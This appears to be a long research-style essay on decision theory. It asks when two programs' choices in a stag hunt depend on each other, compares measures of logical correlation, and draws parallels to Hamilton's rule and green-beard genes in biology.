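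The lopsided stag hunt raises this dispute because UDT 1.1 tells the small hunter to hunt stag even if that hunter is certain it would get more by hunting hare. In the ordinary stag hunt the dispute doesn't arise, since the hunters choose without seeing each other.

Schwarz thinks that a designer who wants cooperative agents should change what the agents care about and leave their decision theory alone. If each prisoner in the prisoner's dilemma cares as much about the other's sentence as about its own, staying silent is best whatever the other does, so it doesn't matter whether the two share an algorithm. In the stag hunt, a hunter who values both payoffs equally assigns a value of 8 to both hunting stag, 6 to both hunting hare and 3 to choosing differently. Under CDT, this hunter should hunt stag if its partner is more than 37.5% likely to do so, compared with 75% for a hunter who cares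 only about its own payoff. The hunter who values both payoffs still has to judge what its partner will do.

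## Which differences between two programs break the dependence

A small change to a program can leave its choice in a stag hunt untouched or reverse it, so the number of differences between two hunters is a poor guide to whether one's choice depends on the other's. The kind of difference matters more. Five partners cover the main kinds:

- The near twin runs the agent's program but differs in some way that plays no part in the choice, such as the length of a fingernail.
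- The different-route partner arrives at the agent's answer by another method.
- The reverser runs the agent's program and then does the opposite.
- The twin with other goals decides in the same way as the agent but wants different things.
- The usual ally agrees with the agent on most problems, though perhaps not on this one.

Suppose a partner hunts hare if its choice does not depend on the agent's (q = 0), so the agent needs a dependence strength of at least 0.75 to hunt stag. Views differ on whether what links two programs is a shared function, a proof, the agent's probabilities or a third program that both run, and they give different advice about the five partners.

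### Near twins

In *Logical Correlation*, niplav would still cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a twin whose right index fingernail had grown slightly longer, because the algorithm has changed so little that its internal states and output are basically the same.

All four views support hunting stag here. The same function determines both agents' choices. The proof that works for an exact copy still works, because the nail does not appear in the code that picks an animal. An agent unsure of its own choice expects its twin to make the same one, and their shared program can serve as a contract between them.

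The dependence is less simple when the two agents can see how they differ. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, starts with identical software twins in identical rooms, where whatever one writes on its whiteboard, the other writes too. He then considers copying errors, some randomness in the rooms, and giving one twin a blue hat and the other a red one. These changes might stop one twin from fixing the exact words on the other's whiteboard. Carlsmith thinks it very plausible that their actual decisions would still be strongly correlated, and that each twin should take the correlation into account to the extent that it remains.

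But the agent observes the hat, so on a strict reading of FDT the two hunters occupy separate nodes, just as hunters at opposite ends of the valley do. A UDT 1.1 agent avoids this by choosing one policy for both colours. An FDT agent could leave the hat out of its description of the problem, but would then need a rule for what it may leave out.

Carlsmith's next case shows why it is hard to write a rule about which differences matter. One twin sees a light that means the other has already chosen, but the light doesn't indicate what the other chose. Some people who see it start to think that the other's choice is now fixed and that nothing they do can bear on it. In a stag hunt, a hunter who reasons this way needs some other source of 75% confidence that its twin will hunt stag before it will do so itself. The twin, who saw no light, may hunt stag expecting the other to do the same. Whether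 the light is an irrelevant difference depends on how the twins' program responds to it.

Carlsmith also describes twins fooling around with no stakes. An exact copy will match any whim, which makes the sense of control vivid, but with even fairly minor differences in psychology, the twins' whims might soon diverge. He thinks this matters little if they still match when the stakes are real, because the real choice is the one the agent is making. Two hunters could therefore behave differently in every idle moment and still have a dependence strength near 1 in the hunt.

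He also warns, crediting Demski, that the more someone's thinking relies on unusual decision theory, the weaker its correlation with the thinking of ordinary people. Suppose a hunter leans towards hare on general grounds but switches to stag only because it expects its near twin to reason the same way. The hunter benefits only if the twin makes the same switch. A twin that has never considered this kind of reasoning will follow their shared general grounds and hunt hare, and the hunter will get nothing.

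### Another route to the same answer

A partner that uses a different method from the agent may match it on every input or only on the current one. For example, a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n matches a program that uses the formula n(n + 1)/2 on every input. Under FDT, the dependence strength for such a partner is 1.

niplav describes a partner that only happens to match. It gives the same output on the inputs at hand, but for completely different "reasons", so a slight change in the input would make its output radically different. niplav counts it as barely similar, since controlling one's own computation gives one little control over its output. It computes another function, so on a strict reading of FDT the dependence strength is 0. If the agent already knows that this partner will hunt stag today, it should hunt stag too, but any decision theory would recommend that.

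A proof-based agent has to prove that the two programs match. For the two adding programs this takes one line of algebra. If the formula is right for n, adding n + 1 gives (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, which is the formula for the next number. Most pairs of programs have no such short proof. A set of notes on the *Same Output Problem* gives the standard result that no procedure can determine whether two programs behave the same way for every pair of programs and every input. No procedure can even eventually output "yes" in all the cases where they do, and only in those cases. The proof compares a program that runs forever with one that first runs some third program and then returns an answer. These two behave alike only if the third program never stops, which no procedure can confirm in every case.

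This result doesn't apply to a single hunt between hunters who are certain to reach a choice, since someone can run both programs and compare their choices. But no finite number of runs can show that two programs agree on every possible hunt, and FDT requires such agreement to treat them as computing the same function.

*How to formalize the notion that a computation implicitly contains another one?* (2022) treats the adding formula as a lucky shortcut and suggests that, in general, a program can reproduce another's results only by implicitly carrying out the same computation. If that is right, matching on every input is more significant, because a partner who always matched the agent would usually contain the agent's reasoning, whatever its code looked like. The post's author has found no definition of "implicitly contains" that avoids both false positives and false negatives.

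The contract view helps least when two hunters choose stag by unrelated methods. They run no program in common, so unless they also adopt a contract, neither has a reason on this view to expect the other to hunt stag.

### The reverser

The reverser contains the agent's whole program and always makes the opposite choice, so its choice depends completely on the agent's. The probability that it hunts stag falls from 1 to 0 when the agent switches from hare to stag, which gives a dependence strength of −1. Hunting stag with it yields 0, so the agent should hunt hare, which yields 3.

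Every view recommends hare when the partner inverts the agent's choice. An FDT agent models both choices as depending on its own function, with the partner's choice reversed. A proof-based agent can prove that stag brings 0 and hare brings 3. If the agent follows a contract, the contract should return hare, because a partner who inverts the instruction will never hunt stag with the agent.

An agent that overlooked the connection could do badly. Suppose the agent hunted hare in 90% of its past hunts with the reverser, which therefore hunted stag in 90% of them. An agent that looks only at the reverser's record expects it to hunt stag again and values hunting stag at 3.6. The agent then hunts stag, so the reverser hunts hare. A CDT agent will make this mistake if it bases its probabilities on that record, and so will an FDT agent that gives the reverser a separate node with no arrow to it.

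### The same procedure with other goals

Carlsmith also imagines twins with different values. One wants a flourishing utopia, and the other, whose values the authorities changed during copying, wants paperclips. He thinks each should cooperate if their choices are correlated strongly enough and mutual cooperation benefits both enough.

The same may not hold in FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares treat goals, like beliefs, as inputs to the decision function, so on a strict reading twins with different goals have separate nodes, as hunters with different beliefs do.

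Whether different goals break the dependence may depend on how the goals enter the calculation. Suppose the agent wants venison and the partner wants hides, but both value a shared stag at 4, a hare at 3 and a failed hunt at 0. If each hunter first reduces the problem to these numbers, as Soares recommends, both run the same calculation on the same inputs and the dependence strength can be 1. If the procedure keeps referring to venison and hides, the inputs remain different.

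Different payoffs are a more serious problem. Suppose the partner values hare at 3.9, so it needs 97.5% confidence in the agent before hunting stag. Both hunters believe they are 95% likely to make the same choice, which is correct as far as their general reasoning goes. Both therefore value hunting stag at 3.8. The agent would hunt stag, but the partner prefers its hare. They used the same procedure and the same estimate of their similarity, yet they chose differently. An agent that works this out in advance should hunt hare too.

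Proof removes the problem because it eliminates the risk. Two proof-based agents that both rank the shared stag above every other outcome will hunt it whether they value hare at 3 or 3.9, because Löb's theorem makes each certain of the outcome. A contract can take both sets of goals as input and still return stag, but the partner will rely on it only if the agent is at least 97.5% likely to obey.

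### The usual ally

Suppose an agent and its partner have agreed on 950 of 1,000 past problems, and now face a stag hunt that pays 4 for hunting stag together, 0 for hunting stag alone and 3 for hunting hare. If the 50 disagreements are scattered at random, the partner will hunt stag when the agent does about 95% of the time, so hunting stag is worth 3.8. But the 50 might be all the stag hunts in the record, with the partner choosing hare each time. In that case the partner's choice in a stag hunt doesn't depend on the agent's, and hunting stag is worth 0. An agent that knows only the total number of disagreements should hunt hare if it thinks this second case is more than about 21% likely.

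Narrowing the record to similar problems only partly helps, because someone has to decide which problems are similar. Suppose the agent hunts stag whenever hare is worth 3.6 or less, and the partner does so whenever hare is worth 3.1 or less. Today hare is worth 3, so both would hunt stag. An agent that doesn't know its partner's limit might use past hunts to estimate how often the partner hunts stag when the agent does. The table assumes that all values of hare within each range are equally common.

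| Past hunts counted: hare worth between | Partner hunts stag when the agent does | Estimated value of stag today |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 and 3.1 | 100% | 4 |
| 2.5 and 3.5 | 60% | 2.4 |
| 2 and 4 | 69% | 2.75 |
| 0 and 4 | 86% | 3.44 |

The agent hunts stag if it uses the narrowest or widest of the four ranges, and hare if it uses either of the other two. All four estimates are accurate for the hunts they include.

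A strict reading of FDT requires the two programs to agree everywhere, so no range has to be chosen, and the usual ally has a dependence strength of 0. A proof-based agent only needs to prove something about the hunt it faces. For example, if both programs call the same subroutine whenever hare is worth less than 3.1, their disagreements elsewhere don't affect the proof. The contract view is similar, since the hunters may share only a rule for stag hunts.

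The verdicts for all five partners are as follows.

| Partner | Shared function | Proof | Probability | Third program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near twin | Stag | Stag | Stag | Stag |
| Different-route partner | Stag if it matches on every input | Stag if the agent can prove the match | Stag if the partner is at least 75% likely to join | Hare, unless they adopt a contract |
| Reverser | Hare | Hare | Hare | Hare |
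| Twin with other goals | Hare on a strict reading | Stag if both rank the shared stag first | Stag if the partner is at least 75% likely to join | Stag if each is likely enough to obey |
| Usual ally | Hare on a strict reading | Stag if a proof covers this hunt | Stag if the partner is at least 75% likely to join | Stag if their contract covers this hunt |

The probability view gives an answer for every partner, but only because the agent supplies the probability. One commenter in an online discussion asked how an agent could calculate it, even in principle. In the commenter's example, a machine copies a person but deletes a random 0.001% of the neurons, or several hundred thousand, and the original needs the probability that the copy cooperates if the original does.

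### Scoring two runs

Counting the features two programs share can't establish the degree of correlation between them. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) discusses Watanabe's "ugly duckling" theorem, which shows that if every possible feature counts equally, any two distinct objects are as similar as any other two. Suppose there are four hunters, and a feature is any property that picks out some group of them. There are sixteen such groups, including the empty one, and any two hunters belong together to exactly four. An agent among the hunters therefore shares four features with its near twin and four with a complete stranger. A measure of similarity has to give some features more weight than others, and MacAskill's doubts about interpretation apply to that step as well.

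niplav's measure gives weight to the output and to the steps just before it. It treats a program as a Turing machine, a simple idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, and records the contents of the tape after every step. Let o₁ and o₂ be the final tapes of the two programs, and l₁ and l₂ the number of steps that each takes. Let D be the distance between two tapes, for example the number of bits in which they differ. The score is

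D(o₁, o₂) + 1 − exp(−Σ γᵏ D(t₁[l₁ − k], t₂[l₂ − k]))

where t₁[l₁ − k] is the first program's tape k steps before it stops, and likewise for the second program. The sum runs backwards from k = 1 until the shorter program has no steps left. The discount γ gives earlier steps less weight. A score of 0 means that the programs are as alike as the measure allows, and higher scores mean less alike.

Suppose the outputs are identical and the tapes differ only in a single bit, one step before the end. With a discount of 0.5, the sum is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the score is 0 + 1 − exp(−0.5), or about 0.39. The table gives this and some other cases with the same discount.

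| How the partner's run differs from the agent's | Score |
|---|---|
| No difference | 0 |
| One bit, two steps before the end | 0.22 |
| One bit, one step before the end | 0.39 |
| Two bits filled in, in the opposite order, during the last two steps | 0.63 |
| Only the final one-bit answer, which is reversed | 1 |
| One unused bit, which differs from start to finish in a long run | 1.63 |

The exponential is greater than 0 and at most 1, so the score is at least the distance between the outputs and less than that distance plus 1. In niplav's words, "Output similarity dominates trace similarity." A partner that reverses the agent's answer therefore scores 1 or more, while a program that reaches the same output by a completely different method scores less than 1. Yet the reverser's choice depends completely on the agent's, while the other program's may not depend on it at all.

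niplav noticed this. Of two such programs, the agent seems to have far more "control" over the one that runs its code and flips every bit. niplav accepted the ranking for the time being and hoped for some way to weigh "computed the same output in a different way" against "computed a different output in a similar way". A commenter asked why the measure should be a distance at all. Statistical correlations can be positive, negative or neutral, and on that model a partner who always does the opposite would have as strong a link as a copy, with the sign reversed. A distance has no negative values.

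The last row of the table is a near twin that remembers its fingernail. Because niplav counts the whole final tape as the output, one stored bit that has nothing to do with hunting counts as a difference in output, and the near twin scores worse than a partner whose only difference is a reversed answer. The hunters could avoid this by clearing their tapes before writing their answers, but that causes another problem. Suppose the agent deliberates for a million steps, clears its tape and writes a 1 for stag, while its partner always writes a 1 on a blank tape without deliberating. The sum stops when the shorter run does, so it compares only the blank tapes and gives the partner a score of 0, the same as an exact copy of the agent.

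niplav suggests adding a penalty when one program runs for longer than the other, which would separate this pair. The same penalty would apply to an exact copy that merely sat idle for a million steps before starting.

Even with a better score, a hunter would need a further step to decide what to do, because the formula does not convert 0.39 into a probability that the partner hunts stag. The formula also requires the outputs of both programs, so an agent that has computed the score already knows what it and its partner will do. niplav would like a measure that can be computed without running the programs.

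### Tracing what influences the answer

Besides the problem with mirror images, niplav objects that the formula compares the states of two runs without accounting for which states influence which. A second formula is meant to capture this influence using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's result among its members. The Shapley value averages how much each member adds over all the orders in which the members could join.

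Here the members are the cells of the tape at some step, and a cell joins by having its bit flipped before the program continues. The calculation gives each cell a number for how much it influences one particular bit of the final output. Each program thus has a list of influences at every step, and niplav compares the two programs' lists. So that mirror-image programs count as similar, the formula rearranges one program's cells, in the same way at every step, to make the lists as alike as possible. The score is 1 if the output bits differ and 0 if they agree, plus an amount less than 1 for the differences between the lists.

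niplav thinks the rearrangements are too permissive, because two programs will match if one is like the other with every pair of neighbouring cells swapped, and intuitively such programs are not much alike. One remedy is to penalize rearrangements that need many swaps, but niplav objects that this would also penalize mirror images. On a tape of 100 cells, reversing the order and exchanging every pair of neighbours each take 50 swaps, so both would get the same penalty.

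The averaging can also hide the difference that the measure should detect. Suppose one hunter goes for stag if either the tracks are fresh or the sky is clear, and another goes only if both are true. Each stores the two facts as two bits. If the tracks are old and the sky is cloudy, both hunt hare. For the first hunter, flipping either bit changes the answer, and then flipping the other has no further effect. For the second, only flipping both bits changes the answer. Averaged over the two orders of flipping, each bit has an influence of one half in both programs, so the lists are identical. But on a clear day with old tracks, the first hunter goes for stag alone while the second hunts hare.

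The calculation also takes a lot of computation, because finding the influence of 20 cells at a single step means continuing the program from 2²⁰ (more than a million) different tapes.

The second formula makes two programs very different if one works out the left half of its answer first and the other starts with the right half, even if they otherwise work in much the same way. The programs should count as closely linked, so niplav regards this failure as the clearest sign that the work is unfinished, and knows no fix that is not an ugly hack. Hunters would run into this problem constantly, since one might check the tracks before the weather and another the weather before the tracks, though both weigh the two in the same way.

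Computer scientists who compare programs for other purposes have met the same obstacle. Churchill, Padon and colleagues (2019) prove that two functions are equivalent by running both on test cases and pairing the states of the two runs by what they mean, even if those states occur at different steps. A good pairing makes the final proof simple, but finding one by brute force is infeasible because the number of ways to interleave two runs grows exponentially with their length. Two runs of ten steps each can be interleaved in 184,756 ways. Partush and Yahav (2014), in *Abstract Semantic Differencing via Speculative Correlation*, face the same problem when they compare a program with a patched version of itself.

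Such methods could remove the problem of order, but they are designed to establish that two programs are equivalent or to describe exactly where they differ. Most also start with programs that are expected to be alike. Trujillo, Takahashi and Cardozo point out in *A Structural Approach to Program Similarity Analysis* that existing measures rely on this similarity, which exists when one program was developed from the other, for example, and are unsuitable when two people have solved a problem in different ways. The methods are usually used for grading, detecting plagiarism and checking that a rewritten program still does the same job. A player in a stag hunt should ignore code that has no effect on the result, whereas a plagiarism checker should notice such code if it was copied.

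### Other ways to compare programs

*Logical Correlation* also considers measures from elsewhere in computer science, such as bisimilarity. Two programs are bisimilar if each can match every move the other makes, and can keep doing so from the states they reach. This test handles mirror images well, but it gives only a yes or a no. niplav wants a spectrum, so that one partner can be more closely linked than another, and thinks that bisimilarity at best enlarges the class of programs that certainly count as close. An agent could safely cooperate in a stag hunt with a bisimilar partner, but the test would not distinguish the usual ally, who is not bisimilar, from a complete stranger.

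Mutual information, which measures how much learning about one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, is more promising. The method is to run both programs from many random tapes and measure how much the course of one run reveals about the other. niplav calls this simple and mathematically beautiful, and would not be surprised if it turned out to be the right definition. But it requires many runs and inputs that can be varied, whereas niplav wanted to compare two programs as given.

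If we compare only the final choices, and each hunter is equally likely to choose stag or hare, an exact copy shares 1 bit of information with the agent and a stranger shares none. A partner who matches 90% of the time shares 0.53 bits, and one who matches 75% of the time, which makes stag and hare equally good, shares 0.19. But the reverser also shares 1 bit, and a partner who matches only 10% of the time shares 0.53. Mutual information measures how strongly the reverser's choice depends on the agent's, but not whether the two choices match or are opposite, which a stag hunter needs to know. The result also depends on which starting tapes one draws, which is the usual ally's problem again. Drawing hunts with hare worth between 2.5 and 3.5 gives a different answer from drawing from a wider range.

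Shared information can also exaggerate the link. A commenter in another discussion gave the example of taking a random number and the next whole number and scrambling each with the same cryptographic hash function. The two results share a great deal of information because both come from one number, but someone with limited computing power who sees only the results can't find the connection or use it.

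niplav's remaining alternative is to translate each program into a causal graph and compare the graphs, perhaps by counting the changes that turn one into the other. Another commenter made a similar proposal and thought the comparison should concern the programs' logic, in some abstract form. This would probably deal with fingernails, since a feature with no path to the choice could drop out of the graph. It would need more than a count of changes, because a copy becomes a reverser if one reverses the last link.

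Another suggestion was to measure how long a program must be to turn one hunter into the other. The exact version is conditional complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* recovers it as a limiting case of its physical measure. The commenter who made the suggestion listed variants, such as using the complexity of all of the partner's intermediate states, or using running time instead of length. The commenter said that all of them make poor distances and by default ignore how the computation proceeds.

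Conditional complexity is useless for a single hunt, because the output is only "stag" or "hare", and one bit is enough to record that whether or not one knows anything about the agent. It becomes informative over many hunts, but then it can rank the wrong partner as closer. Suppose two partners each disagree with the agent on 50 problems out of 1,000. The first partner's disagreements are scattered at random, so describing its answers given the agent's takes about 280 bits. The second disagrees on exactly the stag hunts, which takes only a few words to describe. Conditional complexity therefore ranks the second partner as much closer to the agent, even though that partner will hunt hare whenever the agent hunts stag.

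Measuring the difference in code has the same weakness. One participant in an online discussion guessed that the dependence falls off exponentially with each bit of difference in code, for programs that were not designed to be alike and do not try to be correlated. If each bit removed 1% of the remaining dependence, d would drop below 0.75 after 29 bits. But a near twin might differ by more than 29 bits because of a note about its fingernails, while a single bit can turn a copy into a reverser.

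### What an answer would have to get right

The conditions set by the five partners are hard to satisfy together. To disregard the fingernail, an account has to identify which differences matter to the choice. A natural test is whether removing a difference would change what either hunter does. But this test has to be applied over a range of hunts, and, as with MacAskill's mappings, today's hunt alone is too narrow and the set of all hunts is too wide. Carlsmith's remark about real incentives suggests using hunts that resemble the real one, but the estimates for the usual ally varied from 2.4 to 4 across ranges that all included the real hunt.

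The account must also give the dependence a sign, so that a reverser counts as closely linked but still as a partner to avoid. It must give the agent something to compare with the 75% threshold, either a probability that the partner joins or a dependence strength together with a base rate. Ranking partners by similarity would not be enough.

The agent must also be able to assess the dependence before it knows either program's choice. This favours measures based on the structure of the code, but these have the most trouble distinguishing an irrelevant difference from one that reverses a program's answer.

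Finally, the hunters' assessment of their dependence is part of what they compute. Suppose both apply the same measure to the same pair of programs and get a probability of 0.7 that each would follow the other to the stag. Each then values hunting stag at 2.8, so each hunts hare and gets 3. But two hunters who act on the same number by the same rule will always make the same choice, so if they know this about each other, the correct probability was 1 and both should have hunted stag. A satisfactory account would have to treat the hunters' use of it as part of the programs being compared. It would also have to allow for hunters who arrive at different numbers because one can calculate further or because they started from different priors.

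## Whether dependence comes in degrees: kin selection and green-beard genes

The stag hunt formula works for any dependence strength d between 0 and 1, but the dependence between two programs may not be able to take every value in that range. As a partner's program moves away from the agent's, the dependence might fade gradually, collapse after a few changes, or vanish at the first change that makes the partner compute a different function. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, mentions the idea that an agent should treat exact copies as fully under its "logical control", while its control over merely similar agents "should drop off sharply as logical correlation decreases". The paper leaves open how this would work.

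Part of the drop is arithmetic, because each percentage point of mismatch lowers the dependence strength d by two points, as with the copy that sometimes errs. A partner that matches the agent 90% of the time therefore has a d of only 0.8. If "logical correlation" means how often two programs agree, control falls twice as fast as correlation, but still linearly.

Dependence could fall more steeply when decisions take many steps. If two programs agree on each step 99% of the time, and a single disagreement makes them diverge, the probability that they have not diverged is 90% after ten steps, 61% after fifty and 37% after a hundred.

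The earlier guess that dependence falls exponentially with each differing bit of code has the same form. The participant who proposed it in an online discussion called the underlying model vague, gave no derivation or data, and added that the gain from cooperating must be large enough to outweigh the drop. If dependence falls by 1% per bit, a difference of 29 bits is enough to rule out hunting stag with a partner who otherwise hunts hare, while ruling out cooperation in Yudkowsky and Soares's prisoner's dilemma takes 688 bits.

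Another participant doubted that bits were the right unit and suggested comparing programs at a more abstract level. Changing one bit of a randomly written program may break it, but genomes tolerate many changes. Heat-shock proteins, for example, help cells make working proteins at high temperatures and also hide the effects of some mutations. Fruit flies without normal heat-shock proteins develop deformities from mutations that would otherwise have no visible effect. A mutation that greatly changed how an organism works would also tend to clash with its other parts, so selection would remove it. The participant tentatively concluded that programs shaped by selection may keep their dependence through many small changes.

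### Hamilton's rule

Biologists have a worked-out theory of cooperation between partly similar individuals. It began with the question of how natural selection could favour behaviour that harms the animal performing it, such as the work of sterile insects for their colony. The biologist W. D. Hamilton answered in 1964 that a gene can spread by helping other individuals who carry copies of it. Gardner and West (2010), in *Greenbeards*, state his rule as

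rB − C > 0

C is the cost to the actor, B is the benefit to the recipient, and r is how closely the two are related. If C = 1 and B = 3, selection favours helping a full sibling (r = 0.5), because rB = 1.5 is more than C, but not a half-sibling (r = 0.25), because rB = 0.75 is less than C.

People often describe relatedness as the probability that two individuals share a gene. Gardner and West point out that it is really a statistical measure of how similar two individuals are compared with the population average. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives one formula for it:

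r = (Q − Q̄)/(1 − Q̄)

Q is the probability that the recipient carries the actor's gene, and Q̄ is the probability that a random member of the population does. If 60% of the population carries the gene and the recipient has an 80% chance of carrying it, r is 0.5. If 80% of the population carries it, r is 0 for the same recipient, because it is no more likely to carry the gene than a random member. Solving the formula for Q gives r + (1 − r)Q̄, which has the same form as the earlier expression for the probability that the partner hunts stag, d + (1 − d)q.

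### A stag hunt among relatives

Suppose that a single gene determines whether a hunter hunts stag or hare, and that a share x of the population hunts stag. Because relatives tend to hunt together, each hunter meets its own type with an extra probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population. A stag hunter then earns on average

4(r + (1 − r)x)

while a hare hunter earns 3. This is the agent's earlier formula with r in place of d and x in place of q. If stag hunters are very rare, x is close to zero and they earn about 4r, so they spread only if r is above 0.75. The table shows how common they must be at lower values.

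| Relatedness (r) | Stag hunters spread if their share is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 17% |
| 0.75 or more | 0% |

Unlike the base rate q in a single hunt, x changes as selection acts. With r = 0.5, stag hunters who make up 60% of the population earn 3.2 and become more common until everyone hunts stag. If they make up 40%, they earn 2.8 and die out. A small difference in relatedness can therefore decide whether stag hunting takes over the population or disappears, even though a hunter's payoff rises smoothly with r.

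Hamilton's rule has no term for the base rate x because it was made for simpler cases. Suppose each helper loses C and gives its partner B. A helper receives help with probability r + (1 − r)x and a non-helper with probability (1 − r)x, so the helper does better by rB − C whatever x is. The base rate cancelled in the prisoner's dilemma for the same reason, but it did not cancel in the stag hunt.

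According to *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, biologists can extend Hamilton's rule to games like the stag hunt by replacing B and C with statistical estimates. *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* derives this version by fitting a linear equation that predicts an individual's number of offspring from its own genes and those of its partners. With r = 0.5 and 60% of the population hunting stag, the fit gives B = 2.13 and C = 0.87. Half of 2.13 is more than 0.87, so stag hunters spread. At 40%, the fit gives B = 1.87 and C = 1.13, and they decline. The rule is right both times, but B and C depend on how common stag hunting is. *The inclusive fitness controversy* says that biologists can reasonably disagree about what, if anything, the rule explains in this form. The same doubt applies to the dependence strength d, since an observer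 can calculate it from any record of play without learning what produced it.

The threshold of 0.75 also assumes that relatives don't compete with each other. Gardner and West analyse populations divided into small groups, where most offspring stay in the group they were born into. Suppose each group has ten members and 1% of offspring move away. Then even if stag hunters are rare overall, each of a stag hunter's neighbours is 83% likely to hunt stag too. But with the stag hunt's payoffs, Gardner and West's equations imply that stag hunters still decline if the payoffs have only small effects on fitness. Successful stag hunters have more offspring, but these mostly take places that the offspring of other stag hunters would have filled. This competition doesn't affect an agent choosing how to hunt, since its payoff doesn't depend on who replaces whom.

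### Relatedness at a single gene

Relatives usually share genes throughout the genome, but Hamilton saw that his rule doesn't require this. He imagined a gene that gives its carriers a visible marker and makes them notice the marker in others and help those who have it. Richard Dawkins, in *The Selfish Gene*, used a green beard as the marker, so biologists call such genes green-beard genes. Two carriers have a relatedness of 1 at this gene even if they are otherwise unrelated. Similarly, two hunters' programs may share one decision module and nothing else.

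Suppose a green-beard gene makes its carriers hunt stag with bearded partners and hare with everyone else. If a share x of the population has the gene, a carrier earns 4 with probability x and 3 otherwise, an average of 3 + x. This is always more than 3, so the gene can spread from a single pair of carriers. If the gene instead made carriers hunt stag with everyone, a rare carrier would usually hunt stag alone. By a condition that Gardner and West take from Hamilton, this gene spreads in a well-mixed population only if more than 75% of the population carries it. Similarly, a CDT agent hunts stag with a stranger only if it is more than 75% confident that the stranger will too.

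Biologists disagreed about what relatedness means here. David Queller averaged it over all of a carrier's partners. In a well-mixed population this gives zero, which suggested that Hamilton's rule couldn't explain green beards. Gardner and West replied that only the partners who receive the help should count, and that relatedness among them is 1. A hunter estimating d faces the same choice of whom to count. If one partner in ten shares its module and it can recognize them, it should hunt stag with those partners. If it averages over everyone, it will see only a 10% chance that its partner follows it, and will always hunt hare.

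### Green beards in nature

Red fire ants have a harmful green-beard gene called *Gp-9*. Workers that carry one form of it can smell whether a prospective queen carries the same form, and behead her if she does not. Amoebae and yeast provide better evidence on whether cooperation comes in degrees.

When the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* runs out of food, thousands of cells gather into a single body, and some die to form a stalk that holds up the spores. In *A polychromatic 'greenbeard' locus determines patterns of cooperation in a social amoeba* (2017), Gruenheit, Parkinson and colleagues mixed pairs from 20 strains found in the same area of North Carolina and measured how completely each pair separated into different groups. In 167 of 207 mixtures, the strains separated more than two samples of the same strain did. Separation ranged from about 18% to 100%, so these amoebae did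 not simply accept or reject each other.

Similarity across the whole genome did not predict how far two strains separated (correlation 0.09). Similarity at two neighbouring genes, *tgrB1* and *tgrC1*, predicted it better (correlation 0.49). These genes make cell-surface proteins that bind to each other. In tests on four strains, the more weakly the proteins of two strains bound, the more the strains separated.

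Counting the differences between the genes was not enough to predict how far strains would separate, though. Of three strains tested against a fourth, NC96.1 separated from it most, NC52.3 less and NC71.1 least. If the strains lay along a single scale, NC52.3 should have separated less from NC96.1 than NC71.1 did. Instead, NC96.1 separated from NC52.3 by 50% and from NC71.1 by only 41%. Gruenheit and colleagues conclude that binding depends on particular combinations of differences, not just their number. This counts against measuring dependence by the number of differing bits, at least if programs resemble these genes.

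*A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast* (Wu and Han, 2026) describes a gene called *gsf2* that makes yeast cells stick together in acid. Wu and Han mixed equal numbers of cells with the gene switched on and cells with it deleted. After 36 hours, cells with the gene made up more than 80% of the clumped cells and less than 20% of the free-floating ones. Clumping slowed growth in normal conditions but helped cells survive acid, so the gene, like hunting stag, benefited a cell only when others joined in.

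Wu and Han call the gene a gradient green beard because it varies widely among natural strains. One segment of the protein repeats from 5 to 35 times, depending on the strain, and they think this variation probably affects how strongly the cells clump. Their mixing experiment compared only cells with and without the gene, so it is better evidence for a green beard than for a gradient.

### False beards

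A marker is useful only as long as those who display it also cooperate. Biologists use the term false beard for an individual that has the marker but not the behaviour. Gardner and West show that when helping is costly, selection favours false beards however rare or common they are, because they receive help from true carriers and give none. Gardner and West therefore expect green beards mainly in microbes, where the path from gene to behaviour is short and one mutation is less likely to separate the marker from the behaviour. They think green beards are unlikely to explain much human cooperation.

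Imitators have less to gain from a false beard in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma, where they could exploit a cooperating partner. An imitator who hunts hare gets 3, just as it would without the beard. If a share f of bearded hunters are imitators, true carriers who hunt stag with a bearded partner get 4(1 − f) on average, which is more than 3 when f is below 25%. Below that level selection works against the imitators, but above it true carriers do worse than hare hunters.

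*The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum* describes something close to a false beard. Amoebae with mutations that disabled *tgrB1* cheated in mixtures, but only if their *tgrC1* signal matched their partner's. A strain that also lacked *tgrC1* did not cheat. The *tgrB1* mutants form spores poorly on their own, which probably explains why researchers have not found these mutations in wild strains.

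For programs, a comment in the code such as "this agent follows FDT" would be a green beard that any program could copy. A proof about the partner's behaviour, which FairBot requires, is much harder to fake, because the proof exists only if the program behaves the right way. Sharing a module with the partner doesn't guarantee that it will behave the same way. Gardner and West consider a mutation elsewhere in the genome that switches off the helpful behaviour but keeps the beard, and they find that selection favours it too. Similarly, a partner's program might run the shared module and then ignore its answer.

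### What selection counts as a correlation

The formula for relatives matches the formula for similar agents, but r and d may not measure the same relation. Selection can act on an association between partners' genes whatever its cause. The general form of Hamilton's rule in *The inclusive fitness controversy* covers relatedness from family ties, green beards and any other source. But FDT counts a link between two agents only if both choices depend on the same function.

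Suppose that in the villages with sound or bad knees, knee quality is inherited and villagers mostly hunt with relatives. Hunters with genes for sound knees will then meet more stag hunters than other hunters do. If the stag hunters earn more as a result, selection will favour those genes, even though nobody's reasoning about the hunt has affected anyone else's. An FDT agent would still ignore the association.

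Not every match between partners' behaviour affects selection, however. *Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule with empirical applications* separates associations between genes from similarities caused by the environment. If everyone in a valley hunts stag in dry years, whatever their genes, partners will often match. But carriers of a stag-hunting gene will meet no more stag hunters than anyone else, so the match gives the gene no advantage. So r is closer to the probability an evidential agent would use after taking its surroundings into account than to a simple count of matches.

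Selection depends on how well carriers of a gene reproduce compared with non-carriers, while an FDT agent compares the possible outputs of its own function. Hamilton's rule applies to amoebae whether or not they have beliefs about each other. The success of green-beard genes therefore shows that selection can favor correlated cooperation, but it doesn't show whether an agent should treat a particular correlation as something its choice affects.

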